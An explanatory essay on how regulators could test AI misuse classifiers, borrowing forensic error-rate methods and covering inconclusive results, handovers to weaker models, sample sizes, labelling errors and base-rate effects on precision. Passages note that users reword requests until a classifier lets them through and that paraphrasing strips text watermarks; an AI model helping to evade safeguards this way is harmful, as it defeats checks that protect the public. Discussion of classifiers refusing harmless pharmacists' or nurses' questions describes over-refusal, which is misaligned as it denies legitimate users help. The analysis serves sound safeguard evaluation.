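In an interview with Undark, Maria Cuellar compared a firearms examiner who answers "inconclusive" to a student who gives that answer on an exam. The student clearly doesn't know the answer, so Cuellar thinks it is wrong to give credit for the response. *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle* (2021) takes the opposite view, that scoring inconclusives as errors is a philosophical claim "disguised as forensic methodology". An examiner who answers "inconclusive" hasn't said anything about the gun that could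 be false.

The Ames data give a more practical reason to distrust the 35% figure: much of it seems to reflect laboratory policy rather than failed comparisons. Of the 218 examiners, 96 never answered "inconclusive" on a different-gun set, while 45 did so on all ten, producing 450 of the 735 inconclusives. Some participants explained that they could not declare an elimination when all the guns were the same model. But the 1.0% figure is too generous, because examiners can lower it by answering "inconclusive" whenever they are in doubt.

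Swofford and colleagues favor publishing the full table of results over arguing about the error-rate formula. They imagine one method that always returns "inconclusive" and another that always gets the right answer. Both have false positive and false negative rates of zero, even though the first is useless.

If a regulator needs error rates, Cuellar and colleagues recommend a procedure that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests for medical tests. Both error rates are calculated twice, first counting every inconclusive result as positive and then counting every one as negative. For cartridge cases in the FBI/Ames study, treating inconclusives as identifications gives a false positive rate of 51.4% and a false negative rate of 1.76%. Treating them as eliminations lowers the false positive rate to 0.92% but raises the false negative rate to 25.6%.

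### Escalation and weaker models

*How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner who can answer "inconclusive" is in effect using two thresholds and declining to decide on anything between them. Developers can set up a classifier the same way, so that it passes items with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a stronger classifier, a human reviewer or a less capable model.

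In this hypothetical test, the provider hands the uncertain requests to a weaker model.

| | Answered normally | Handed to weaker model | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,700 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Harmful | 50 | 100 | 850 | 1,000 |

A vendor could advertise a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5% only by counting a handover as harmless when the user is innocent and as a successful block when the user is guilty. The FDA's procedure rules this out. If every handover counts as a block, the rates are 3% and 5%. If every handover counts as letting the request through, they are 1% and 15%.

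A regulator is better placed than a court to assess uncertain results because it can find out what happened to the person afterward. If the item went to a second automated check, only the final outcome matters, so the test should cover both checks together. If it went to a human reviewer, the vendor should also report the number of reviews, since each one reduces the user's privacy.

A handover to a weaker model is harder to score. A harmless user gets a worse answer, which is a partial false positive. Whether a harmful user was stopped depends on the weaker model's output, so someone has to test that model too. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests from Fable 5 to one less capable model and flagged cybersecurity requests to another, so each pairing of topic and model would need its own test.

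Anthropic said that over 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no such handover, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). That figure counts whole sessions and mixes harmful ones with harmless ones, so it isn't a false positive rate. Better figures should be possible, because the system shows developers which classifier blocked a request and separates these blocks from the model's own refusals, according to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*. A test report should also separate the two, since a provider can't fix the model's refusals by adjusting the classifier.

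### Who decides what the right answer was?

The Ames researchers knew which gun had fired each cartridge, but there is no such known answer for a dual-use request, such as the vaccine scientist's question about growing a pathogen. Anthropic writes that its classifiers have to learn what "we consider 'in scope' and 'out of scope'", so a test against the company's own labels measures how well the classifiers follow company policy.

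One option is to ask a panel of experts and take the majority view. Two forensic researchers proposed something similar in 2020 to decide when an examiner should have answered "inconclusive". Swofford and colleagues object that scoring people against a panel measures agreement, not accuracy. Cartridge-case comparisons at least have a factual answer that the panel could get wrong, but for many dual-use requests there may be no standard beyond the panel's judgment. A regulator therefore probably has to measure agreement, and should say that this is what it is measuring.

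The choice of panel can change the measured false positive rate considerably. Suppose one panel labels 1,000 requests as harmless and the classifier flags 30 of them, a false positive rate of 3%. A second panel agrees on everything except 20 of the flagged requests, which it considers harmful. By its labels, the same classifier wrongly flagged 10 of 980 harmless requests, or about 1%.

A vendor could avoid this problem by dropping the disputed requests, but that would bring back the fault of missing answers. It would be better to publish rates for the requests on which the experts agree and report separately how the classifier handles the rest. Experts may also agree more often about whether a request falls under a law that clearly states what it forbids than about whether the request is dangerous.

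### Other differences between examiners and software

Testing examiners is slow. Baldwin and colleagues had to fire thousands of cartridges and wait months for replies. A developer can run a classifier on millions of items for little money, although getting reliable labels is expensive. Developers therefore can't use the cost of running the classifier, a common excuse, to justify thin evidence. But vendors update their software often, and each update may call for a new test.

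Examiners differ from one another, and most in the 2014 Ames study made no false matches, but every copy of a classifier makes the same mistakes. If it wrongly blocks a common question from pharmacists, it will probably do so for pharmacists everywhere, and running a second copy won't catch the error.

The biggest difference is that people who want to get past a classifier reword their requests until something works, while the marks a gun leaves don't change in response to the examiner. PCAST's conditions don't cover such opponents. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) shows what can happen when a forensic-style standard is applied to a system they try to defeat.

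Tamim and Khan studied watermarks, which are statistical patterns in a language model's word choices that let software recognize the text as AI-written. A watermark detector sorts items into two groups and makes the same two kinds of error as a safety classifier, although it doesn't look for misuse. Tamim and Khan generated 30 short texts with each of three watermarking methods, ran the detectors, and then had a small language model paraphrase the texts. They also scored each method out of 60 on 12 criteria based on the *Daubert* factors and NIST guidance for digital evidence.

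| Method | Missed before rewording | Detections lost after rewording | Human-written texts wrongly flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 21 / 30 (70%) | 100 / 100 | 0 / 237 | 37 |
| Unigram | 25 / 30 (83%) | 41 / 41 | 0 / 237 | 40 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 24 / 30 (80%) | 58 / 59 | 10 / 184 (5.4%) | 35 |

SynthID-Text was the only method with false positives. Its detector can also return "uncertain", and it did so for all 24 watermarked texts it missed. Excluding those results, as PCAST excluded inconclusives, would leave six watermarked texts and no misses. Moving the threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of the verdicts.

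The Unigram result is more worrying for anyone designing a standard. Unigram missed the most texts and lost every detection after rewording, yet its 40 points were just enough for a rating of "conditionally forensic ready". Robustness was only one of the 12 criteria, so a method could make up the points elsewhere, for example with peer review and good documentation. One of the framework's three compulsory requirements covered error rates, but it required only that they be documented and that others could compute them, not that they be low. Tamim and Khan conclude that adversarial testing has to be done alongside the scorecard, not as part of it.

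These error rates shouldn't be applied to commercial products. The texts were only 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), the samples were small, and Google's own version of SynthID may perform differently. The problem with the scorecard doesn't depend on the exact rates, though. A regulator that scores misuse classifiers by adding up points could likewise approve one that fails whenever someone rewords a request.

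### Should the standard be lower or higher than in court?

One argument for a lower standard is that a false fingerprint match can help send someone to prison, while a false flag usually deprives the user of an answer or a few minutes. Another is that a demanding standard causes delay. Anthropic defended its very broad first biology classifier by arguing that the alternative was to hold the model back until the safeguards had improved much further.

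Criminal courts deliberately accept some misses to protect the innocent, so forensic researchers have concentrated on false positives. Fewer than half of the firearms studies that Cuellar examined for a 2025 paper reported both false positive and false negative rates. For a classifier meant to stop help with biological weapons, one miss could do more damage than thousands of wrongly refused questions. A regulator that copied the forensic emphasis on false positives could easily end up with a classifier that rarely refuses legitimate questions but misses most dangerous ones.

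A forensic examiner usually looks at evidence from one crime, and the defendant's lawyer can question the examiner in court. A mandated classifier checks everyone, including people nobody suspects of anything, so its errors repeat across a whole population. Singh and Devi point out that even a defendant can't cross-examine a machine-learning model, and that its developer may refuse to disclose the code. Someone whose request is blocked normally gets no hearing.

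These arguments confuse how low the error rate has to be with how good the evidence for it has to be. Mild consequences are a good reason to tolerate a higher error rate, but they are a poor reason to accept weak evidence, because a regulator can't judge whether a reported false positive rate of 3% is tolerable unless the true rate is close to 3%.

Urgency is a better reason to ask for less evidence before launch. If a second independent study would take months, and people could do serious harm in the meantime, a regulator might reasonably accept one good study at first and require the second soon after launch. This would be much harder to justify for a classifier whose flags go straight to the police, since a later study can't undo a report the service has already made.

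## How many test cases does a claimed error rate need?

PCAST's upper bound of 3% for 100 comparisons with no errors comes from a short calculation. A regulator can reverse that calculation to find how many test cases it should ask for before believing a claimed error rate.

### A test with no errors

Suppose the true false positive rate is p and the tester draws n harmless cases independently. The classifier passes any one case with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

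(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this formula to plan small drug trials, in which often no patient suffers the side effect the researchers are worried about. When p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 operations. It is too rough for fewer cases. For 10 cases it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

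To support a false positive rate of at most 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, with 95% confidence, a vendor therefore needs about 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 harmless cases with no false positives. To support 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. If a regulator wants 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the 6,000 to about 9,200.

Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a new test for a rare genetic disorder. The test had given no positive results in 13,000 newborns, so the upper bound on its false positive rate was about 1 in 4,300. Then it came back positive for Casey, the daughter of one of the three authors. Follow-up tests showed that she didn't have the disorder, so her result was the test's first false positive.

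### A test with a few errors

If the classifier makes x errors in n cases, the upper bound is the error rate at which a test of that size would produce x errors or fewer only 5% of the time. In symbols, it is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with the sum running from i = 0 to x

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases go wrong. Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson bound, and free online calculators can work it out. It doesn't mean that there is a 5% chance that the true rate is higher, a misreading that Kaye criticized in *PCAST's Sampling Errors* (2016).

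| False positives | Upper bound if the test had 6,000 cases | Cases needed to support 0.05% | Cases needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 6,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 9,500 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 0.10% | 12,600 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 0.18% | 21,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 0.28% | 34,000 | 1,700,000 |

A vendor should usually test more than the minimum of 6,000 cases, because a single false positive fails a test of that size. Suppose a classifier's true rate is 0.01%, five times better than a limit of 0.05%. It still has a 45% chance of failing the 6,000-case test. With 21,000 cases, the regulator can allow up to five false positives, and the same classifier passes about 98% of the time. The larger test is therefore fairer to good vendors, and it is no easier for bad ones to pass, since a classifier whose true rate is exactly 0.05% has only about a 5% chance of passing either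 test.

The vendor has to choose the number of cases in advance. If it gets one false positive in 6,000 cases and keeps testing until the bound looks better, it has several chances to get a better bound by luck. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the zero-error formula to detectors of AI-written text, notes that a tester who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a different calculation.

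A regulator should also specify in advance the formula for calculating the margin of error. The familiar "plus or minus" formula is useless when a classifier makes no errors on the test, because it gives a margin of zero however small the test is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against these margins for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. When errors are rare, they can mislead in much larger tests too.

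The four methods that PCAST considered acceptable give upper bounds on the error rate from 1.9% to 3.2% when there are zero errors in 100 cases. Kaye pointed out that an expert who wanted to minimize the reported error rate could pick the method with the lowest bound. The methods nearly agree once there are several errors, but with zero errors they still differ, even in large tests. Under the most lenient method, a vendor could support a claimed error rate of 0.05% with about 3,800 error-free cases instead of 6,000.

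Smith and colleagues preferred a Bayesian method, which combines the test results with an estimate made beforehand. After talking to the test's developers, they started from a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 and updated it with the 13,000 clean results to get 1 in 14,000. Other reasonable starting points gave 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 30,000. The method helps a doctor who needs one best estimate for one patient. But a vendor seeking approval has a reason to start from an optimistic guess, so the upper bound is probably the better basis for a rule.

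### Many cases from the same people

These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but false flags cluster on the same people. A tester therefore learns less from 20 questions from one pharmacist than from one question each from 20 unrelated people.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per user and r measures how much more alike one user's results are than those of different users. The result is the equivalent number of independent cases. Every case counts in full when r is 0, but when r is 1, all of a user's cases have the same result and together count as one.

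Suppose a company tests its classifier on 100,000 harmless exchanges, 20 from each of 5,000 users, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the exchanges give about as much information as 34,000 independent ones. If the classifier made no errors, the upper bound is about 0.009%, rather than the 0.003% that 100,000 independent exchanges would give.

The effective sample size is much smaller if a few users supply most of the exchanges. Suppose 80 users supply 1,000 exchanges each and another 4,000 users supply 5 each. This is still 100,000 exchanges, with an average of about 25 per user. But m must now be the average weighted by exchanges, which is about 800. The design effect rises to 81, and the test is equivalent to only about 1,200 independent cases.

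Language model evaluations have the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a correction for tests with several questions about the same passage. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) simulated tests made up of 250 groups of related questions. Allowing for the groups made the margin of error 1.4 to 2.1 times as large, depending on how alike the questions in a group were. The tests were therefore only as precise as tests with half as many independent questions at best, and less than a quarter as many at worst.

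r can't be estimated from a test without errors, because every user's results are identical. The tester has to take r from an earlier test, or lower the threshold until the classifier makes enough mistakes to estimate it. Estimates from a few groups are also unreliable. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, so a set of attack prompts built from 20 templates has too few.

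Drawing one exchange at random from each user is simpler. It removes the dependence between exchanges from the same user, but it estimates the error rate for the average user rather than the average exchange. A programmer who works with a model all day would count the same as someone who asks it for one recipe.

### Mistakes in the labels

Adding test cases doesn't help if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose 0.1% of the cases labeled harmless are actually harmful. A perfect classifier flags all of them, and the tester records each as a false positive. In a test of 300,000 cases labeled harmless, that produces 300 apparent errors, a rate of 0.1%, which is 100 times the target of 1 in 100,000. A test ten times as large would give a more precise estimate of the same 0.1% rate.

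Labeling mistakes in the harmful set have the same effect. If 2% of the cases labeled harmful are harmless, a perfect classifier passes them and appears to have a miss rate of 2%.

Spot checks are too weak to rule out labelling errors at very low rates. In its consultation on accuracy standards, Ofcom proposed inspecting a random sample of items when a dataset was too large to check in full. The rule of three applies to labels as well, so an inspector who checks 300 labels and finds no mistakes can only conclude that fewer than about 1% are wrong. That limit is 20 times the 0.05% error rate the vendor may be trying to prove.

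Blind double labelling works better. Two qualified people label each item without seeing the classifier's output or each other's label. If they disagree, a third person, also blind to the classifier's output, chooses between their labels.

Suppose that 1% of the traffic is harmful and that each labeller mistakes 5% of the harmful items for harmless. With one labeller, about 0.05% of the "harmless" set is harmful, which is already as large as a limit of 0.05%. If two labellers err independently and a third always settles their disagreements correctly, the share falls to 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000, which is still too high to prove a rate of 1 in 100,000. The true share is probably higher, because an ambiguous or cleverly worded request is likely to fool both labellers.

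Labelling 300,000 items twice, at two minutes per label, takes 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. A tester who samples live traffic can avoid most of this work when counting false positives, because every false positive is among the flagged items. If the classifier flags 300 of the items, the labellers need to double-label only those 300. A rough count of the harmless items among the rest is enough to calculate the false positive rate.

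The labellers shouldn't see only the 300 flagged items, though. People who know that the software has flagged an item may be inclined to agree with it, which would lower the measured false positive rate. The tester can mix the flagged items with a larger number of unflagged ones and not tell the labellers which are which.

### Why misses are harder to count

The shortcut doesn't work for misses, because they are among the items that the classifier let through. To support a miss rate of at most 1%, a tester needs about 300 harmful cases, all of which the classifier catches. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, labellers would have to read about 3 million random requests to find 300 harmful ones.

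Reading a smaller sample of the unflagged items leaves the miss rate very uncertain. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 900 harmful requests and passes 10 million others. Labellers read a random 3,000 of the passed requests and find nothing harmful. The upper bound on the harmful share is 0.1%, so up to 10,000 of the 10 million could be misses. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to over 90%.

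Testers can't easily collect cases of some kinds of harm. Much child abuse material is illegal to possess unless a specific legal defence applies, so Ofcom expected that it might have to get test data from law enforcement agencies. It also worried that it might not find several separate collections of these images, in which case a vendor could have trained its classifier on many of the test images. Even police collections contain only what somebody has already discovered, which may well be easier to detect than the rest.

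Testers can create synthetic cases instead, for example by having a language model write thousands of requests for attack code. This is cheap and avoids exposing anyone's private messages. But generated requests may be more explicit or more alike than real ones, and if a similar model wrote the classifier's training examples, the test will probably understate the miss rate. The design effect applies here too, so 10,000 synthetic prompts, with 500 from each of 20 templates and an r of 0.1, are worth about 200 independent ones.

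Expert-written cases can be more realistic. A virologist or penetration tester knows which missing step an attacker would need help with, and can disguise the request as ordinary work. But experts who try hard to fool the classifier will find more misses than typical misuse would produce, while those who write textbook questions will find fewer. Expert cases are also expensive, so the sets are small, and a perfect score on 100 cases is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%.

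Public collections aren't much bigger. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI models produce harmful outputs, considers sets of up to 2,100 prompts. A perfect score on the largest set gives an upper bound of 0.14%, or 1 in 701, on the failure rate. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, a system that fails once in 1,000 attempts would get a perfect score 59% of the time.

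Another option is targeted sampling, in which the tester looks for real cases in the most likely places, such as user complaints, banned accounts or messages that contain certain keywords. These cases are genuine, but they are the ones people already knew how to look for. The search and the classifier are both likely to miss a request that avoids the usual keywords, so the measured miss rate will usually be too low. Adding a random sample of everything else helps, but, as with the 10 million unflagged requests, that sample has to be very large to be informative.

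Ofcom also proposed targeted sampling of harmless material, with extra "near-neighbours", meaning legal content that resembles the illegal kind, such as pornography in a test for child abuse material or religious content in a test for terrorism. This shows where a classifier is weak, but it inflates the overall false positive rate unless the tester reweights the results. For example, if half the harmless test items are near-neighbours with a false positive rate of 2%, and the other half are ordinary items with a rate of 0.01%, the raw average is about 1%. If near-neighbours make up only 1% of harmless traffic, the rate in use will be about 0.03%.

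### Separate rates for separate groups

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose 95% of harmless requests are in English and the classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of them, while the other 5% are in Welsh and it wrongly flags 0.8%. The overall rate is just under 0.05%, so the classifier would meet a limit of 0.05% even though it wrongly flags harmless Welsh requests 80 times as often as English ones.

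The rule of three also applies within groups, but each group needs its own cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, describes using the rule for patients of a particular age or sex. In a test of 6,000 requests with 5% in Welsh, only 300 are Welsh. If the classifier makes no errors on those, the test supports a claim that its error rate in Welsh is at most 1%. This limit reflects the small number of Welsh requests and isn't evidence that the classifier performs worse in Welsh.

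To support a claimed false-positive rate of 0.05% separately in ten languages, a vendor needs at least 60,000 clean cases. If the regulator also wants separate figures for five professions within each language, the minimum rises to 300,000 across 50 groups. The number of harmful cases grows in the same way if each group needs its own miss rate. Even a 1% limit on that rate would take about 15,000 harmful cases, and there may be no lawful way to collect that many for biological weapons or child abuse.

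Several bounds together are also less certain than any one of them. If each of ten independent bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is about 40%. A simple correction is to calculate each bound at 99.5% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 5.3, so each language needs about 10,600 clean cases instead of 6,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with the same problem for large collections of events not yet observed.

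The regulator doesn't need this correction if it approves a classifier only when all ten languages pass. A classifier that exceeds the limit in Welsh, for example, has at most a 5% chance of passing the Welsh test, however many other tests there are. But if the vendor may sell the classifier in whichever languages pass, it has ten chances to pass a test by luck, and the regulator should require the stricter bounds.

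## Why can a classifier with few false positives still be wrong most of the time it flags?

If a classifier passes a large enough test, there is good evidence that its false positive rate is low. But a regulator can't tell from that rate alone how many of the flags will be right, because that also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If harmful requests are very rare, wrongly flagging even a tiny share of the harmless ones can produce more false flags than correct ones.

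### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Suppose N items reach a classifier and a share p of them are harmful, so p is now the base rate. If the classifier detects a share s of the harmful items, it correctly flags spN of them. There are (1 − p)N harmless items, and with a false positive rate of a, it wrongly flags a(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

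precision = sp / (sp + a(1 − p))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a harmful item is flagged into the chance that a flagged item is harmful.

A hypothetical AI service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of harmful exchanges and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. Each day, it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and wrongly flags about 50,000 of the 99,999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 950 / 50,950, or 1.9%, with about 53 false flags for every correct one.

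A flag is still informative because it raises the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 54, but harm remains unlikely because the initial chance was so low.

If 1 in 1,000 exchanges were harmful instead, the same classifier would make 95,000 correct flags and still about 50,000 false ones, so precision would be 66%. The table shows how much precision changes with the base rate when the software, threshold and both error rates stay the same.

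| Base rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500,000 | 25,000 | 99.9% |
| 8 in 100 | 7,600,000 | 46,000 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 50,000 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 50,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

When only 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, better detection would hardly improve precision. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges would have a precision of 2.0%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 3.7%. If a classifier catches nearly everything, roughly half its flags are correct when its false positive rate equals the base rate, which here is about 1 in 100,000. To support a claim of that rate, a vendor would need to test about 300,000 harmless exchanges without a single false positive.

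### What a balanced test leaves out

Suppose the vendor tests this classifier on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests. If it correctly flags 9,500 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5 of the harmless ones, the vendor can truthfully advertise a precision of 99.9%. That figure holds for a service where half of all requests are harmful, but no ordinary service has that high a share.

Even a test that corrects for the base rate can use one that is far too high for a particular service. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, notes this problem and reports precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, drawn from public chat data. It acknowledges that 8% is only a proxy, because the figure describes malicious queries from users, while the benchmark is about models' behavior. At 8%, the example classifier would seem almost perfect.

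*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) deals with a related problem in tests of the models themselves. It multiplies a model's failure rate for each kind of harm by how often that kind comes up in real chats. The results are rough, but they can change which failures look most important.

A classifier with higher overall accuracy can also catch fewer harmful items when false positives must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested safety classifiers with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a 1% false positive rate, one classifier caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. In the example, even a 1% false positive rate would mean a million false flags a day.

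The UK's National Crime Agency asked for test datasets with explicit ratios of benign to illegal content. Ofcom agreed that detection tools would mostly process benign material, but its advice on minimum standards doesn't require a fixed ratio. Leaving the ratio open is defensible for the false positive rate, which testers measure only on benign items, and the miss rate, which they measure only on illegal ones. But the ratio affects precision, accuracy and F1, so an applicant that reports any of these should have to state the base rate it assumed.

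Ofcom also notes that when it accredits a tool, it doesn't yet know which service will use it. An applicant could therefore give precision at several base rates, as in the table above. When Ofcom considers an order against a particular service, it could use the row that matches that service.

### Intrusion alarms and private messages

Computer security researchers had encountered this problem by 2000. That year, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considered a small computer network that produced a million log records a day and assumed two attempted intrusions a day. Each attempt affected ten records, so 20 of the million records, or 2 in 100,000, were signs of an attack.

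Even if the system detected every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate, a more realistic detection rate of 70% would lower the share of real alarms only to 58%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, that share would be about 2%, and Axelsson wrote that by then no one would care when the alarm went off.

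Axelsson supported this last point with evidence from operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, having no experiments on security staff. That evidence suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars have apparently relied on the same effect. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice to attack an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

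Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) quote Axelsson's advice to judge false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. For the example classifier, "53 false flags per correct flag" is much more useful to a regulator than "a false positive rate of 0.05%".

The same argument came up when the EU considered requiring services to scan private messages for child abuse material. Scientists who opposed the plan wrote in an open letter that scanning just one app's messages in the EU would produce "millions of errors every day". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked what this estimate was based on and added that people had made the same argument against PhotoDNA, an image-matching tool, but "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized."

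Global Village Space's *Controversial EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material* reports a version of the scientists' argument that uses 140 billion WhatsApp messages a day and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On those figures, scanning one message in a hundred would produce 1.4 million false alarms a day. The 0.1% rate is an assumption, so the estimate is reliable only if that rate is accurate.

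The PhotoDNA comparison is weaker because PhotoDNA looks for copies of known images, so its record is little evidence of how accurately classifiers recognize new ones. A later open letter, quoted by CyberInsider, limited its claim about errors to unknown material.

Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* points out that whom investigators scan determines the base rate. If they scan only suspects, and 1 in 1,000 of the suspects' messages is illegal instead of 1 in 100,000, the share of flagged messages that are illegal rises from 1.9% to 66% with no change to the software. The article adds that better models, higher thresholds and more review would also reduce the problem.

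Targeting doesn't guarantee a high base rate, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions. The sweep found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### How rare is misuse in practice?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many requests to an AI service ask for help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The nearest figures measure other things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many messages show signs of a mental health crisis. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the user was vulnerable or that the AI might distort their view of reality. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release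 by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT gave answers that OpenAI doesn't allow.

| Source | What was counted | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with a severely vulnerable user | about 330 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort reality | 76 |
| OpenAI | Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 50 |
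| OpenAI | Messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 10 |
| Williams and colleagues | Disallowed sexual content in answers | 110.2 |
| Williams and colleagues | Answers that help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 |
| Williams and colleagues | Disallowed answers on extremism | 4.6 |
| Williams and colleagues | Disallowed answers on self-harm | 3.7 |

The same calculation applies to a classifier that looks for users in crisis rather than misuse. If the example classifier had the same error rates on this task, about half of its flags for suicidal thoughts would be correct, and about 16% of its flags for psychosis or mania would be.

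These figures aren't directly comparable, because a conversation contains many messages and a user may have many conversations. OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning or intent is 0.15% of users in a given week. That is three times its rate per message, although the two figures are based on slightly different definitions. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

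Sharma and colleagues screened out users with malicious intent, so their figures can't be used as a rate of misuse. Over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human labels. But this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing, so it is a loose test for a figure about severe cases.

The figures from Williams and colleagues are probably closest to what a misuse classifier would face, but they count disallowed answers instead of harmful requests, so a request for help with an attack isn't counted if the model refuses it. The sample also leaves out business customers, software developers' direct access and conversations with attached files. The rates are also unstable, with disallowed answers on extremism going from 0.1 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 under the next three models in the study.

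A more basic difficulty is that companies measure base rates with classifiers, which make false positives too. If the company in the example counted flags, it would conclude that 0.051% of exchanges are harmful, which is 51 times the true figure. It could subtract the expected false positives, but a small error in the assumed false positive rate would greatly change the result. If it assumed a rate of 0.049% when the true rate was 0.05%, it would estimate about twice the true base rate.

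The company would do better to have experts label a random sample of flags. In a sample of 2,000, they would find about 37 harmful requests, enough to estimate roughly how many the classifier catches. The company would still need the miss rate to estimate the total number of harmful requests.

The share of queries a classifier flags is an upper limit on the share it flags correctly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a classifier for Claude, tested on a month of real traffic, flagged 0.05% of queries. At most 1 in 2,000 queries was therefore flagged correctly, and the actual share may have been much lower.

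Counts of banned accounts are even less useful as a base rate. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Misuse seems unlikely to have grown eightfold in half a year. The total also depends on how hard Anthropic looks for violations, and it includes accounts banned for reasons such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

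### What a second check can repair

The obvious way to raise precision is to check each flag again. Suppose the service sends its 50,950 daily flags to a second classifier that keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct flags and 500 false ones, which raises precision from 1.9% to 63%. But the second classifier also wrongly clears 95 harmful exchanges, so the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%.

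This works well only if the second classifier doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the false flags are nurses' questions about drug overdoses, and both classifiers always flag them as attempts at poisoning. The second check then keeps those 10,000 false flags plus 1% of the other 40,000, and precision is only 7.6%. The second classifier has to be tested on harmless items that the first one flagged, because the nurses' questions would be a tiny part of ordinary traffic and a vendor that tested on that traffic might never notice the problem.

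*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers some evidence that combining different kinds of check works better than combining similar ones. It tested a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, alongside separate language models that read the text. The probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. However, the researchers measured the correlation on attempted attacks, which shows that the checks tend to miss different attacks, but they could still wrongly flag the same harmless questions.

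Human reviewers can be a more independent check, but it would take a lot of them. At two minutes per flag, reviewing 50,950 flags a day would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly 210 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Each would read 240 exchanges per shift, of which four or five would be harmful. If the second classifier worked as well as in the first case, six people could review the remaining 1,355 flags. Including the nurses' questions would raise the number of reviewers needed to 47.

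Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirm 95% of the flagged exchanges that are harmful and 2% of those that are harmless, the original 50,950 flags yield about 900 correct confirmations and 1,000 wrong ones. More than half of the people whom the service then bans or reports would be innocent, even though a human had checked every case.

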